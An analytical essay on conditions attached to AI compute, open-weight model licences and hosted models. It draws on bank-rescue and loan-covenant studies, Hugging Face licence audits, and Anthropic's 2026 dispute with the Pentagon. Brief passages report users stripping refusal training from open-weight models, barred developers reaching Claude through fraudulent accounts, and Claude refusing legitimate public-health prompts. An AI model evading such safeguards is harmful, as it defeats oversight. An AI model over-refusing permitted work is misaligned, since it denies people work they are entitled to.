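Conditions on publicly funded compute have the same gap. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, limits its users to approved work, for example. A company could fully comply by running its approved project there while using its own chips for a system it would never have described in an application. National programmes that allocate computing time in the United States, Britain and India would face the same difficulty with any such restriction. The restriction does bind an academic group that has no chips of its own, because the grant doesn't free up any chips for other work.

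A funder can also attach conditions to how researchers plan their work. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review asks applicants for certain research grants to describe the harms their project might do to society and how they would reduce them. A panel reviews the statement before the university releases the money. This condition avoids the problem with earmarks because applicants cannot meet it with safety work they have already done on something else. But the panel reviews the plan for only one project, so a researcher can still fund a more troubling project from another source.

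### Rescued banks

Outsiders seldom see how AI developers divide their compute, so it is hard to tell whether developers have shifted risk in these ways. Banks disclose far more. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the US Treasury began buying preferred shares in banks under the Capital Purchase Program, the largest part of the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). It invested $205 billion in 707 institutions, which in return accepted limits on executive pay, dividends and share repurchases. Some of these limits were meant to discourage excessive risk.

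Meanwhile, regulators were watching the banks' capital ratios, which compare a bank's own funds with its assets. The main ratio gives less weight to safer classes of asset, but it counted every mortgage, safe or risky, at half its value. A bank with 8 units of capital and 100 of mortgages had a ratio of 8 to 50, or 16 per cent. If it replaced all its reliable borrowers with people likely to default, its ratio would still be 16 per cent, and it would earn more interest until the defaults began.

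In *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, a 2012 working paper published in a journal two years later, Duchin and Sosyura tested whether banks did this. They read the filings of publicly traded banks to find out which had applied for the money. Of the 521 banks in their sample, 416 had applied and the Treasury had approved 329. They then compared how approved and refused banks changed after the rescue. For mortgages, they had records of applications as well as loans, so they could tell whether a bank had changed its standards or merely attracted different customers. They also compared mortgage decisions within the same small district, typically of about 4,000 people, to account for local housing conditions.

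| Measure | Change at approved banks, relative to refused banks |
|---|---|
| Approval rate for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income | Up 4.9 percentage points |
| Average interest yield on loans | Up 1.2 percentage points |
| Investment in riskier securities | Up 6.8% |
| Investment in lower-risk securities | Down 11.2% |
| Loan losses written off | Up 6.2% |
| Capital ratio | Up 13.6% |
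| Estimated risk of default | Up 21.4% |

Approved banks lent to riskier people and companies than refused banks did, though they did not lend noticeably more. The extra risk outweighed the extra capital, but a regulator who looked only at the capital ratio would have concluded that the approved banks had become safer.

The Treasury did not choose banks at random, so the approved ones might have taken more risk anyway. To account for this, Duchin and Sosyura matched banks of similar financial health. They also used the location of banks' headquarters, which should not affect lending except through approval. Banks headquartered in the district of a congressman on one of two relevant subcommittees were more likely to be approved. The results were similar.

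Duchin and Sosyura's main sample omits the 17 largest recipients. Those banks received about 80 per cent of TARP's money, according to *Exiting TARP Repayments by the Largest Financial Institutions*, an audit by the programme's special inspector general. When Duchin and Sosyura added them, the rise in approvals of riskier mortgages grew from 4.9 to 6.0 percentage points. In a later study covering 1980 to 2014, described in Esade's *Risky business*, Del Viva and colleagues conclude from the behaviour of bank shares that rescues encourage risk-taking.

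It is less clear that the conditions caused this. Fifty-one banks were approved but declined the money, so the pay limits never applied to them, yet their lending became riskier by about as much as that of the banks that accepted. Duchin and Sosyura infer that approval itself encouraged risk, because a bank that the Treasury had judged worth saving could expect to be saved in future. The effect was stronger at larger banks, which a government is less likely to let fail. But this is a small group, and these banks chose to decline, in some cases because they already had enough capital, so they may have had their own reasons to take more risk.

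The rescue is therefore good evidence that a recipient can look safer on the provider's measure while becoming more dangerous, but weak evidence that conditions cause this. The conditions do not seem to have prevented it either. In the same data, banks that received a disciplinary order from a regulator, such as an order to stop a particular practice, tightened their lending, especially to risky borrowers. Some of these banks were probably in enough trouble to cut back without an order, but the result at least suggests that specific instructions from a supervisor restrained lending in a way that limits on pay did not.

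### Leaving early to escape the terms

In *Escaping TARP*, Wilson and Wu (2012) studied which banks returned the money and left the programme in 2009. Banks that had paid their chief executives highly in 2008 were significantly more likely to leave early, which fits many bankers' complaints about the pay limits. But the banks that left also tended to be larger and more profitable, with stronger capital ratios and fewer troubled loans, and banks that raised private capital that year were more likely to repay. Some banks probably wanted to leave because of the pay limits, but whether they could depended on their financial strength.

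This is a form of adverse selection, in which the banks with the best outside options left and the Treasury kept the weaker ones. But leaving doesn't seem to have changed how the banks lent. Duchin and Sosyura found that banks that repaid in 2009 had increased their risk somewhat less than approved banks in general, though the sample was too small for a precise estimate. If the pay limits had been holding risk down, these banks should have increased it more once the limits no longer applied.

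Banks' rush to leave the programme weakened another condition. The original terms barred repayment for three years, but legislation in 2009 removed the bar. That November the Federal Reserve told the large banks still in the programme they could leave once they had raised a dollar of new common equity for every two dollars they repaid. According to the inspector general's audit, as quoted by HousingWire, regulators relaxed this requirement within weeks, partly because banks were pressing to escape the pay limits and the stigma of a rescue. The Los Angeles Times article *Regulators bent TARP rules* reports that Bank of America, Wells Fargo and PNC benefited, and that the government missed a chance to make them strengthen their finances further.

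The equity requirement directly affected whether a bank could survive another crisis. The pay limits affected this only indirectly, but they mattered a great deal to the people who decided whether the bank stayed in the program. A compute provider that combines a safety test with an irritating commercial demand could have the same problem, because recipients who want to escape the demand will try to leave the whole arrangement.

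### Lenders who intervene after a breach

The main evidence that conditions can make recipients more cautious comes from bank loans. Most loans to companies contain covenants, which are promises about the borrower's behavior or the state of its finances. For example, a borrower might promise to keep its net worth above $1 billion and have to show every quarter that it has. If it falls short, the lender can demand the whole loan back at once, even if the borrower has never missed a payment.

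When a borrower breaches a loan condition, lenders usually waive the breach and ask for something in return. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, give the example of Digital Generation Systems, which breached a limit on its debts in 2005. Its lenders cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, raised its interest rate by a percentage point, halved the capital spending they allowed, and began to check that spending every quarter instead of every year.

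Such breaches are common. Nini and colleagues found that nearly 40 per cent of the US public companies they studied breached a covenant at some point between 1996 and 2008. The average company's assets grew by 10 per cent in the year before a breach and shrank by 6 per cent in the year after. After a breach, companies borrowed less, paid less to shareholders and held more cash. The chance of a forced change of chief executive rose from about 1.5 per cent a quarter to about 4 per cent. Cash flow then recovered, and the companies' shares did better than those of comparable companies.

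A company that breaches a loan covenant is usually doing badly, and might have cut back even if its lender had done nothing. To separate the lender's effect, Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment*, compared companies just above and just below the covenant threshold. If borrowers must keep their net worth above $1 billion, a company with $1.05 billion should differ little from one with $0.95 billion, except that the second company's lender gains the right to intervene. The lender therefore probably caused any sudden change in behaviour at the threshold. Using loans from 1994 to 2005, they found that a breach reduced quarterly capital spending by about 1 per cent of the company's capital stock, a 13 per cent fall from its earlier level.

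The effect of a breach varied widely between borrowers. Spending fell by 1.7 per cent of capital at companies that had not dealt with their lender before, but by only 0.2 per cent at those with a long relationship. It fell by 2.3 per cent at companies with one lender and by 0.3 per cent at those with a large group of lenders. Chava and Roberts think this suggests that lenders intervene where they have most reason to fear that managers will misuse money.

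Lower capital spending does not necessarily mean lower risk, because a lender may stop a sensible expansion as well as a reckless one. Chava and Roberts caution against treating the fall in spending as either good or bad. Ersahin, Irani and Le (2017), in *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms*, used census records of individual workplaces and found that the cuts fell on side businesses and poorly performing units, so lenders do seem somewhat selective. The lower debts and larger cash holdings that Nini and colleagues observed are a closer measure of risk, because they make a company less likely to fail.

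Some loan covenants limit spending directly, whether or not the borrower has breached the agreement. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2006), in *Creditor Control Rights and Firm Investment Policy*, examined 3,720 loan agreements and found that 32 per cent put a ceiling on capital spending. When a new agreement introduced a ceiling, almost half the borrowers had previously been spending more than it allowed. Afterwards fewer than 10 per cent did, and over 60 per cent spent just below it. The ceilings held down capital spending, but a borrower can still change how much it spends on staff, research or advertising.

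Lenders may not even need to intervene. Some riskier loans have covenants that leave the owners in control but automatically restrict certain actions once the company crosses a threshold. *High-Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects* (Bräuning, Ivashina and Ozdagli, 2023) found that investment drops suddenly in these cases too. Similarly, a compute contract could require a developer whose model failed an agreed test to stop expanding its training runs until it had dealt with the problem. The cloud company would not have to threaten to cut off the developer's access.

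Covenants can also increase lending, because a lender with some protection will lend where it would otherwise refuse. In the model in *Financial Covenants, Firm Financing, and Investment* (Adler, 2025), covenants raise total investment by 4.7 per cent, despite the costs that firms bear to avoid breaches. If conditions on compute worked the same way, each recipient might become more careful while the number of recipients grew. That growth would be welcome in medical research, but much less so if the new recipients were building frontier systems.

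### Whether a minimum discourages voluntary effort

A laboratory that voluntarily spends 20 units on safety might cut that to 10 when a provider sets a minimum of 10, either because it takes the minimum as the expected standard or because it resents the requirement. In an economics experiment published in 2006, participants chose whether to set a minimum on how much effort another participant made on their behalf. Most set no minimum, and on average they got more effort than those who set one. Many of the people under a minimum saw it as a sign of distrust and did less.

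Later researchers repeated the experiment three times with 364 people and got results that largely conflicted with the original. Imposing a minimum still reduced voluntary effort, but mostly not by much. At the end of each session, the researchers also asked participants how motivated they would feel in various imaginary workplaces, and these answers did resemble those in the original study. Participants said control would make them less motivated, although it had affected them much less when they played for money.

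This is a reason to discount what AI developers tell a provider about how they would react to a minimum. In other respects, the experiments are a poor guide to how companies behave, because the employee who resents a rule seldom sets the safety budget. The experiments also concern low minimums, which leave people with a lot of voluntary effort they could withdraw. A high minimum may discourage people just as much but still make them do more than they would have chosen without one.

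### From banks to AI developers

The comparison with banks holds for AI developers in several ways. Compute is fungible in much the same way as capital. Recipients who dislike a condition will look for a way out, and the strongest have the most alternatives. A government that has publicly chosen a developer as a trusted partner may find it awkward to punish that developer later, and the developer will presumably realize this. However, expecting a rescue would encourage only some kinds of risk. A government can save a developer from bankruptcy or treat it leniently after a minor breach, but no rescue would help if the developer's system caused a catastrophe that killed everyone.

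The covenant studies apply less well here, because a lender loses money when a borrower fails and so has its own reason to monitor the borrower and intervene. If a developer's model harms the public, the company that sold it the chips has usually already been paid. A cloud company can still end a lease, but it would lose a customer. Governments have more reason to intervene, though those that now control chip exports mostly use that power for other purposes.

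The greatest difference is that outsiders can measure risk-taking better at banks than at AI developers. Duchin and Sosyura could detect risk that the capital ratio didn't show because they also had data on borrowers' incomes, interest rates, loan losses and share prices. The quality of a mortgage also becomes clear fairly quickly, since many defaults come within the first two years. A developer that skips its safety tests may go for years without an accident, and the first one could be very large. There are also too few frontier developers for the sort of comparison that Duchin and Sosyura made between hundreds of banks.

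Even the banks' simpler measures depend on accounting rules that AI lacks. Chava and Roberts limited their study to covenants on net worth and on short-term assets relative to short-term debts, because lenders define these in a standard way, whereas "debt" can mean different things in different contracts. "Safety research" is much vaguer than "debt". Processing power is easier to count, which may be one reason BIS, the US export-control agency, bases its data-centre rule on it. But a rule based on processing power doesn't distinguish a weather model from an untested frontier system, just as the capital ratio didn't distinguish good mortgages from bad ones.

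Public computing programmes could partly solve this problem because they accept some applicants and reject others, as the Treasury did with banks. A researcher could follow both groups and compare everything they went on to build, including work on other machines. Instead of bad loans, the researcher would need to count something else, such as models that applicants released without the tests they had promised.

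## Conditions in open-weight model licences and how many survive reuse

Open-weight models give researchers far more recipients to study than compute does. Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, hosts well over a million of them, and many programmers who reuse one publish their own work under a licence. Researchers can compare that licence with the original model's to check whether the provider's conditions were passed on to the next user.

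### What the licences require

Many restrictive licences contain what researchers call behavioural-use clauses, which forbid particular uses of a model. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 restrictions. Almost all the licences prohibited discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Some also prohibited giving medical advice with an unaccredited system, or helping to build nuclear weapons. Meta's terms for its language model Llama 2 forbade developers to hide their system's known dangers from users. That rule comes closest to a condition on safety work, but a developer could satisfy it by never looking for dangers.

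Other conditions depend on the recipient's size. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to meet additional licensing requirements before they could use Llama 2. Permissive licences allow almost any use but still have conditions. The two most common, MIT and Apache 2.0, require anyone who redistributes a model to include the licence text and any copyright notice.

People can get an open-weight model from someone other than its developer, so restrictive licences often require recipients to pass the terms on. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) quotes the terms that Google then set for its Gemma models, which required anyone who shared Gemma, or a model derived from it, to give the new recipient a copy of the agreement.

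A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it or see what they do with their copies. Before release, it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often remove that training. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) notes that nobody has found a reliable way to prevent harmful changes to an open-weight model, though researchers are trying to make such changes more expensive.

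California's AI Transparency Act still relies on licences. It requires developers to mark the content their systems generate and to make licensees keep the marking. If a developer learns that a licensee has disabled the marking, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. But if the licensee has its own copy, the developer can do little except write a letter or go to court.

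### How common restrictive licences are

Researchers have counted the licences on Hugging Face several times. The shares in the table exclude models without a licence, except in the last row, which covers the 500 most-downloaded models, licensed or not.

| Date and source | Models | Use restrictions | Permissive or other open-source licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024, McDuff and colleagues | 174,163 | 24.0% | 55.6% (Apache and MIT only) |
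| April 2025, Jewitt and colleagues | 605,367 | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| 2025, McDuff and colleagues | almost 650,000 | 12.1% | 61.5% |
| January 2026, Chae and colleagues | 500 | 21.2% | 61.4% |

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the source for the second row, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) for the third, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) for the last. The two 2025 counts differ on use restrictions, probably because the teams classified licences differently.

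The share of models under restrictive licences rose quickly at first, from 1 per cent in September 2022 to 24 per cent in January 2024. McDuff and colleagues describe continued growth since then. The number of these models did grow, from 41,700 to roughly 79,000, but their share halved because developers released models under other licences even faster.

Some developers also publish restrictions where users may never see them. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2 per cent of the 500 models Chae and colleagues examined. It releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, but neither the licence nor the models' documentation mentions the policy. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without conditions on use, so Chae and colleagues think it would often override a separate usage policy.

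### Whether a court would enforce the terms

Henderson and Lemley, a computer scientist and a law professor, doubt that courts would enforce many of these licences. They start with copyright licences, which permit what the law would otherwise forbid, such as copying a novel. If copyright doesn't protect a model's weights, people don't need the developer's permission to copy them, so the developer can't make that permission conditional on accepting its terms.

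Copyright protects software that programmers write, but it may not protect model weights. Weights are numbers that a training process produces, and a court might regard them as purely functional. Chae and colleagues point out that copyright also requires a human author, though they add that no court has settled the question for weights.

A developer could argue instead that the user agreed to a contract. Henderson and Lemley see several problems with this. A contract binds only the people who dealt with the developer, so it may not reach someone who got the model from a third party. Courts in some parts of the United States also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying that copyright law allows. Federal laws against hacking and breaking digital locks give developers only limited help. Chae and colleagues add that US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website links to without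 asking the user to accept them.

Many developers forbid customers to use a model's output to train a competing model. Henderson and Lemley expect these terms to be harder to enforce in court than bans on harmful uses, because they also face objections under competition law.

Developers have acted as though they share these doubts. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order against a user. Almost all licences for open image generators such as Stable Diffusion prohibit making sexual images of people without their consent, yet many people have used the models to make them. In 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used the models this way, but the developers did not. The cost of suing is a poor explanation, since some of these developers are among the world's largest companies. They may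 prefer an untested licence, which still deters some people, to one that a court has struck down.

Courts do enforce conditions in ordinary open-source licences. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) cites a French appeal court that awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange in 2024 for breaching an open-source licence. That case concerned software, so it doesn't answer the objection about weights. Until a court rules on a model licence, nobody can be sure whether Henderson and Lemley are right, so a provider should not assume they are wrong.

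They see some benefit in weak enforcement, because private terms can discourage honest research and protect developers from competition. For the same reasons, they would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to prohibit.

### The case for use restrictions

In defence of behavioural-use clauses, McDuff and colleagues argue that licences can fill the gap while slow legislatures catch up, and that a developer often knows things about its model that a general law could not take into account. For example, a translation model that makes frequent mistakes may be fine for holidaymakers but dangerous for medical records, and its developer can write a licence that allows the first use and forbids the second.

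They also think that the clauses make developers more willing to share their work. Without them, a developer worried about misuse may have to choose between releasing a model with no restrictions and not releasing it. The developers they interviewed described this tension, but there were only four of them. Loan covenants encourage lending in a similar way, but a lender can enforce a covenant. If a clause reassures a developer enough to release a dangerous model, and users then ignore the clause, the public is worse off than if the developer had withheld the model.

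In their later paper, McDuff and colleagues concede that tools for tracking whether users obey the clauses are "severely lacking". Existing software can detect that a project uses a particular model, but not whether it does so for a forbidden purpose. They suggest hidden marks in models and their output, and public systems for reporting complaints. A mark might show which model produced a fake photograph, but not who ran the model.

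Chae and colleagues instead reply that enforcement need not depend on courts. A website could ask users to acknowledge a model's restrictions before they download it, let people report misuse, and remove models that repeatedly cause problems. They also propose a version of Apache 2.0 with the forbidden uses built in, so that the licence and the policy no longer conflict. These measures would at least tell users what the rules are. Removing a model from a website makes it harder to find but doesn't affect the copies people already have. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to establish whether any of these measures reduces misuse.

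### From models to applications

Jewitt and colleagues ran the largest audit of what happens to model licences when programmers build applications. They collected records of 1.6 million models from Hugging Face and selected the 9,112 that more than 20 users had "liked". They then searched GitHub, the main website for sharing software, for Python code that mentioned one of these models, and kept only code that loaded the model. This left about 136,000 projects and 6,999 models. They scanned each project's licence files and compared its licences with the model's.

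They could classify both licences for 362,424 links between a model and a project, and judged that the licences conflicted in 35.5 per cent of these. In almost all the conflicts, the project had a permissive licence and the model did not. Most conflicts involved models with AI-specific licences, the type that usually forbids certain uses. When a model had such a licence, the project using it had one of the same type only 0.4 per cent of the time.

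The 35.5 per cent therefore covers popular models that programmers had put to use, not all 1.6 million. It also depends heavily on how Jewitt and colleagues read the licences. Their rules treat an application as non-compliant if it doesn't carry the model's terms forward. When they applied the rules behind the European Commission's licence-checking tool to the same stage, the figure was 3.2 per cent, and with an earlier study's rules it was 1.1 per cent. Those rules ignore most of the special terms in AI licences, so they probably miss real conflicts.

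That may be too strict for some projects. Code that loads a model by its Hugging Face name usually downloads it when the program runs, so the project itself may not contain a copy. In that case, the author's MIT licence covers only the author's own code. Whether the author must also reproduce the model's terms depends on each model's licence. A user can still find those terms by following the link to Hugging Face.

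### From one model to the next

The evidence is clearer when somebody modifies a model and uploads the result, because the new model contains an altered copy of the old one. Laufer and colleagues used records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to trace fine-tuned models, those trained further for a particular purpose, back to the models they came from. Across 320,065 pairs of original and fine-tuned models, the licence changed in 14.98 per cent, or about 48,000.

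Laufer and colleagues counted the changes in each direction between every pair of common licences, then ranked the licences to fit these counts as closely as possible. Licences for Gemma and Llama models came near the top, and licences without use restrictions came near the bottom. About 84 per cent of the changes were from a higher-ranked licence to a lower-ranked one. When people changed Gemma's licence, they most often replaced it with Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which includes Gemma's use restrictions.

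Not all 48,000 changes removed a restriction on use. For instance, the ranking places MIT above Apache 2.0, but a model that moves from one to the other loses no such restriction. But over 60 per cent of the licences on Hugging Face are Apache, MIT or similar, so many of the models that kept their licence had no restrictions on use to begin with. The loss rate among restricted models could therefore be much higher than 15 per cent.

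### Missing notices under permissive licences

The 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues covers only permissive licences (MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD), which don't restrict uses. They use the term "permissive-washing" for labelling a model as free to use without supplying the documents that the licence relies on. They started with 124,278 chains, each linking a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that used the model. In 28,724 of these, all three had a permissive licence. They then scanned for the full licence text and a copyright notice.

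Only 3.2 per cent of the 4,077 models in these chains had both documents, compared with 74.2 per cent of the 16,408 applications. Large organisations did no better than others, with both documents present for seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent publishers. An application's author cannot preserve a notice that the model's developer never supplied, so in these cases the developer made full compliance impossible.

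Jewitt and colleagues then checked whether applications that used the few models with complete documents had kept the copyright notice. They found the notice in 121 of 2,104 cases, or 5.75 per cent. The test ignored punctuation and capital letters but otherwise required matching text, so it would have missed credit given in other words. As with the earlier audit, there is also a question about applications that load a model without containing a copy.

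### Ignorance, carelessness and deliberate evasion

None of these audits shows why the terms disappeared. A programmer may not know that a model has restrictions, may know but not bother to copy them, or may remove them on purpose.

Some programmers probably don't know the licence terms, since many developers leave them out of the files or publish them elsewhere. Those who find the terms may not understand them. Jewitt and colleagues cite a study in which even legal experts struggled to say which software licences were compatible.

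There is also good evidence of carelessness. Keeping a copyright notice takes almost no effort, and a programmer gains nothing by deleting it, yet about 94 per cent of the applications in the 2026 audit lacked it. In Jewitt and colleagues' earlier audit, software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4 per cent of the conflicts between models and applications, so developers could have fixed most of them without giving up the model. Laufer and colleagues found that the documentation for a modified model was about half as long as the original's. In about 30 per cent of cases it included a phrase such as "automatically generated", which suggests that software had filled in at least part of it.

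The audits give no evidence that deliberate evasion is the main reason conditions disappear. If it were, conditions that cost money should disappear more often than harmless ones. But applications kept a non-commercial licence, which forbids them to make money from the model, in 6.7 per cent of cases, about as often as they kept a copyright notice. This is a weak test because the two audits measured different things, and some programmers surely do remove terms on purpose.

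A missing clause doesn't show that anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose. A programmer can publish a harmless recipe app built on Llama under the MIT licence, or use Llama to write malware and keep every licence file intact. To measure forbidden uses, researchers would have to examine what a sample of applications does, and they would still miss private use. The audits do show that many programmers receive a model's terms in a form that is easy to overlook, or not at all, and terms they never read cannot make them more careful.

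### Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

A dispute in March 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish a breach even when everyone knows which model a company used. On 19 March Cursor, which sells AI tools for programmers, launched a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor's announcement did not mention that Composer 2 was built from Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model. Users soon found Kimi's name in technical details of the service and asked for an explanation.

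A poster in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, quoted Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5. It is the MIT licence with one added condition. A commercial product that uses the model, or anything derived from it, must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" on its user interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

Cursor then confirmed that it had used Kimi. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said the original model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest. That split would not by itself remove the obligation, because the clause covers derived works. A co-founder said, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog".

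Cursor said that its hosting partner's terms covered its use of the model. Moonshot supported this account, saying that Cursor had used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company, as part of an authorised commercial partnership. A developer can offer a model to the public on one set of terms and agree on different terms with a particular customer. If Moonshot did so here, Cursor had no duty to display the name, whatever its revenue. Nobody has established that Cursor broke the licence.

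An auditor who could see only the public licence and Cursor's screen might have recorded a violation. The GitHub auditors couldn't see private agreements either, although few hobby projects are likely to have one.

The episode also suggests that publicity can help enforce licence conditions. Within four days of the launch, users had identified the model and Cursor had acknowledged it, without any lawsuit. But Cursor is a well-known company with customers to lose, and the condition concerned credit, which anyone can check by looking at the product. Publicity would be much less effective against an anonymous user who breaks a rule against malware.

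### Developers that loosened their own terms

Sometimes the developer itself removes the restrictions. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, attached forbidden uses to its V3 model but released the later R1 under the MIT licence, as McDuff and colleagues report. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, first published Dolma, a collection of training text, with restrictions on use. It then switched to a licence without them, which allowed it to release the OLMo models, trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0 as it had planned.

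Developers that restrict how their models are used also give up a valuable label. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, rejects licences that exclude particular fields of activity, so a model whose licence forbids military or medical uses is not open source by that definition.

A developer that restricts its model may lose some of its most careful users to competitors, because a company whose lawyers dislike the terms for Llama can choose among many capable models under Apache 2.0 or MIT. Less scrupulous users may stay and ignore the terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that a similar preference for openness explains why people who modify models so often loosen the licence, even where this may breach the original terms.

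Stable Diffusion began with restrictions on use, switched to an open-source licence and later went back to restrictions, according to McDuff and colleagues. They take such changes as a sign that developers care how people use their models but are unsure what to expect from clauses that no court has tested.

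## Conditions on hosted models, and the Pentagon's refusal of Anthropic's terms

A developer that hosts its model can enforce its terms with more than a licence. It can check who a customer is before opening an account, monitor the customer's requests, train the model to refuse some requests, and close the account.

### Identity checks, refusals and withdrawal

Monitoring raises *p*, the chance that the provider detects a breach, and the threat of a closed account raises *L*, the recipient's loss if it is caught. The model's refusals reduce what the recipient can gain from a breach, so they work even when nobody is watching.

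In the earlier example, with a 10 per cent chance of detection, a recipient who complied gave up 20 and ended with 80, while one who cheated ended with 90 on average. If the 20 is the value of the forbidden uses, and the model refuses three-quarters of them, cheating adds only 5 to the 80 and still loses 10 on average. The cheat ends with 75, so complying is now the better choice, even though the provider is no more likely to detect cheating.

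Models also refuse requests from people with good reasons to ask. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

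Developers have tried to solve this by vetting some users and giving them broader access. The approach is most common in cybersecurity, where the same request can come from someone repairing a system or someone attacking it. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals verify their identity to use its models for work that might otherwise trigger a refusal. They must still follow OpenAI's usage policies. In April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which offered its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic briefed senior US officials before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos, and later gave government partners access.

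There is little public evidence on how users behave after vetting. An identity check establishes who customers are and makes them easier to find after a breach, but it doesn't improve their security practices. A vetted account is also more dangerous in the wrong hands than an ordinary one, because the model refuses fewer requests. Developers are well placed to study this, and could compare the same customers' requests before and after vetting, including how often they trigger an investigation.

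Some barred users get around the checks. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but it said in February 2026 that Chinese AI developers had accessed it through thousands of fraudulent accounts. A provider knows only about the evasion it detects, so the number of accounts it reports closing is weak evidence of how many remain open.

### Claude on classified systems

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, involved a customer whose identity was clear and a form of hosting that gave the developer much less control than usual.

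US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. The district court's order describes how Claude Gov's safeguards differ from those on the commercial service.

| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic trains the model before handing it over |
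| Monitoring | Software detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Software gives prompts a risk score that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Full list of restrictions | Fewer restrictions, which Anthropic can enforce only as a contract |
| Control after delivery | Anthropic can close an account | Anthropic cannot see prompts, or alter or shut down the model |

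Anthropic therefore had little more ability to enforce its terms on Claude Gov than Moonshot has to enforce its terms on a downloaded copy of Kimi. Anthropic could complain, go to court, or refuse to supply the next model, but it would have had trouble learning of a breach.

Anthropic's policy for the department was fairly permissive, allowing foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. The department seems to have been comfortable with these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

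### The negotiations

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already exchanging emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research and engineering. Amodei also argued publicly for limits on AI in surveillance and weapons, in an essay and a newspaper interview.

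Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it didn't, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. Alternatively, the department might treat Anthropic as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act, which it thought could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

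Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

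On 2 March, Michael signed the memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat, and the formal designation followed on 3 March. Yet on the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### Two lawsuits

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, section 3252 of the code that governs the armed forces and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so on 9 March Anthropic challenged the first designation in a federal district court in California and the second in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

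On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. Her injunction still allowed the department to choose another supplier by ordinary means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the FASCSA designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

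Judge Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a hearing, and had exceeded its powers under section 3252. "The broad measures imposed on Anthropic were illegal and baseless," she wrote. She rejected only one of Anthropic's claims in full, that the president had violated the separation of powers. She also rejected parts of other claims that concerned agencies which had done little or nothing.

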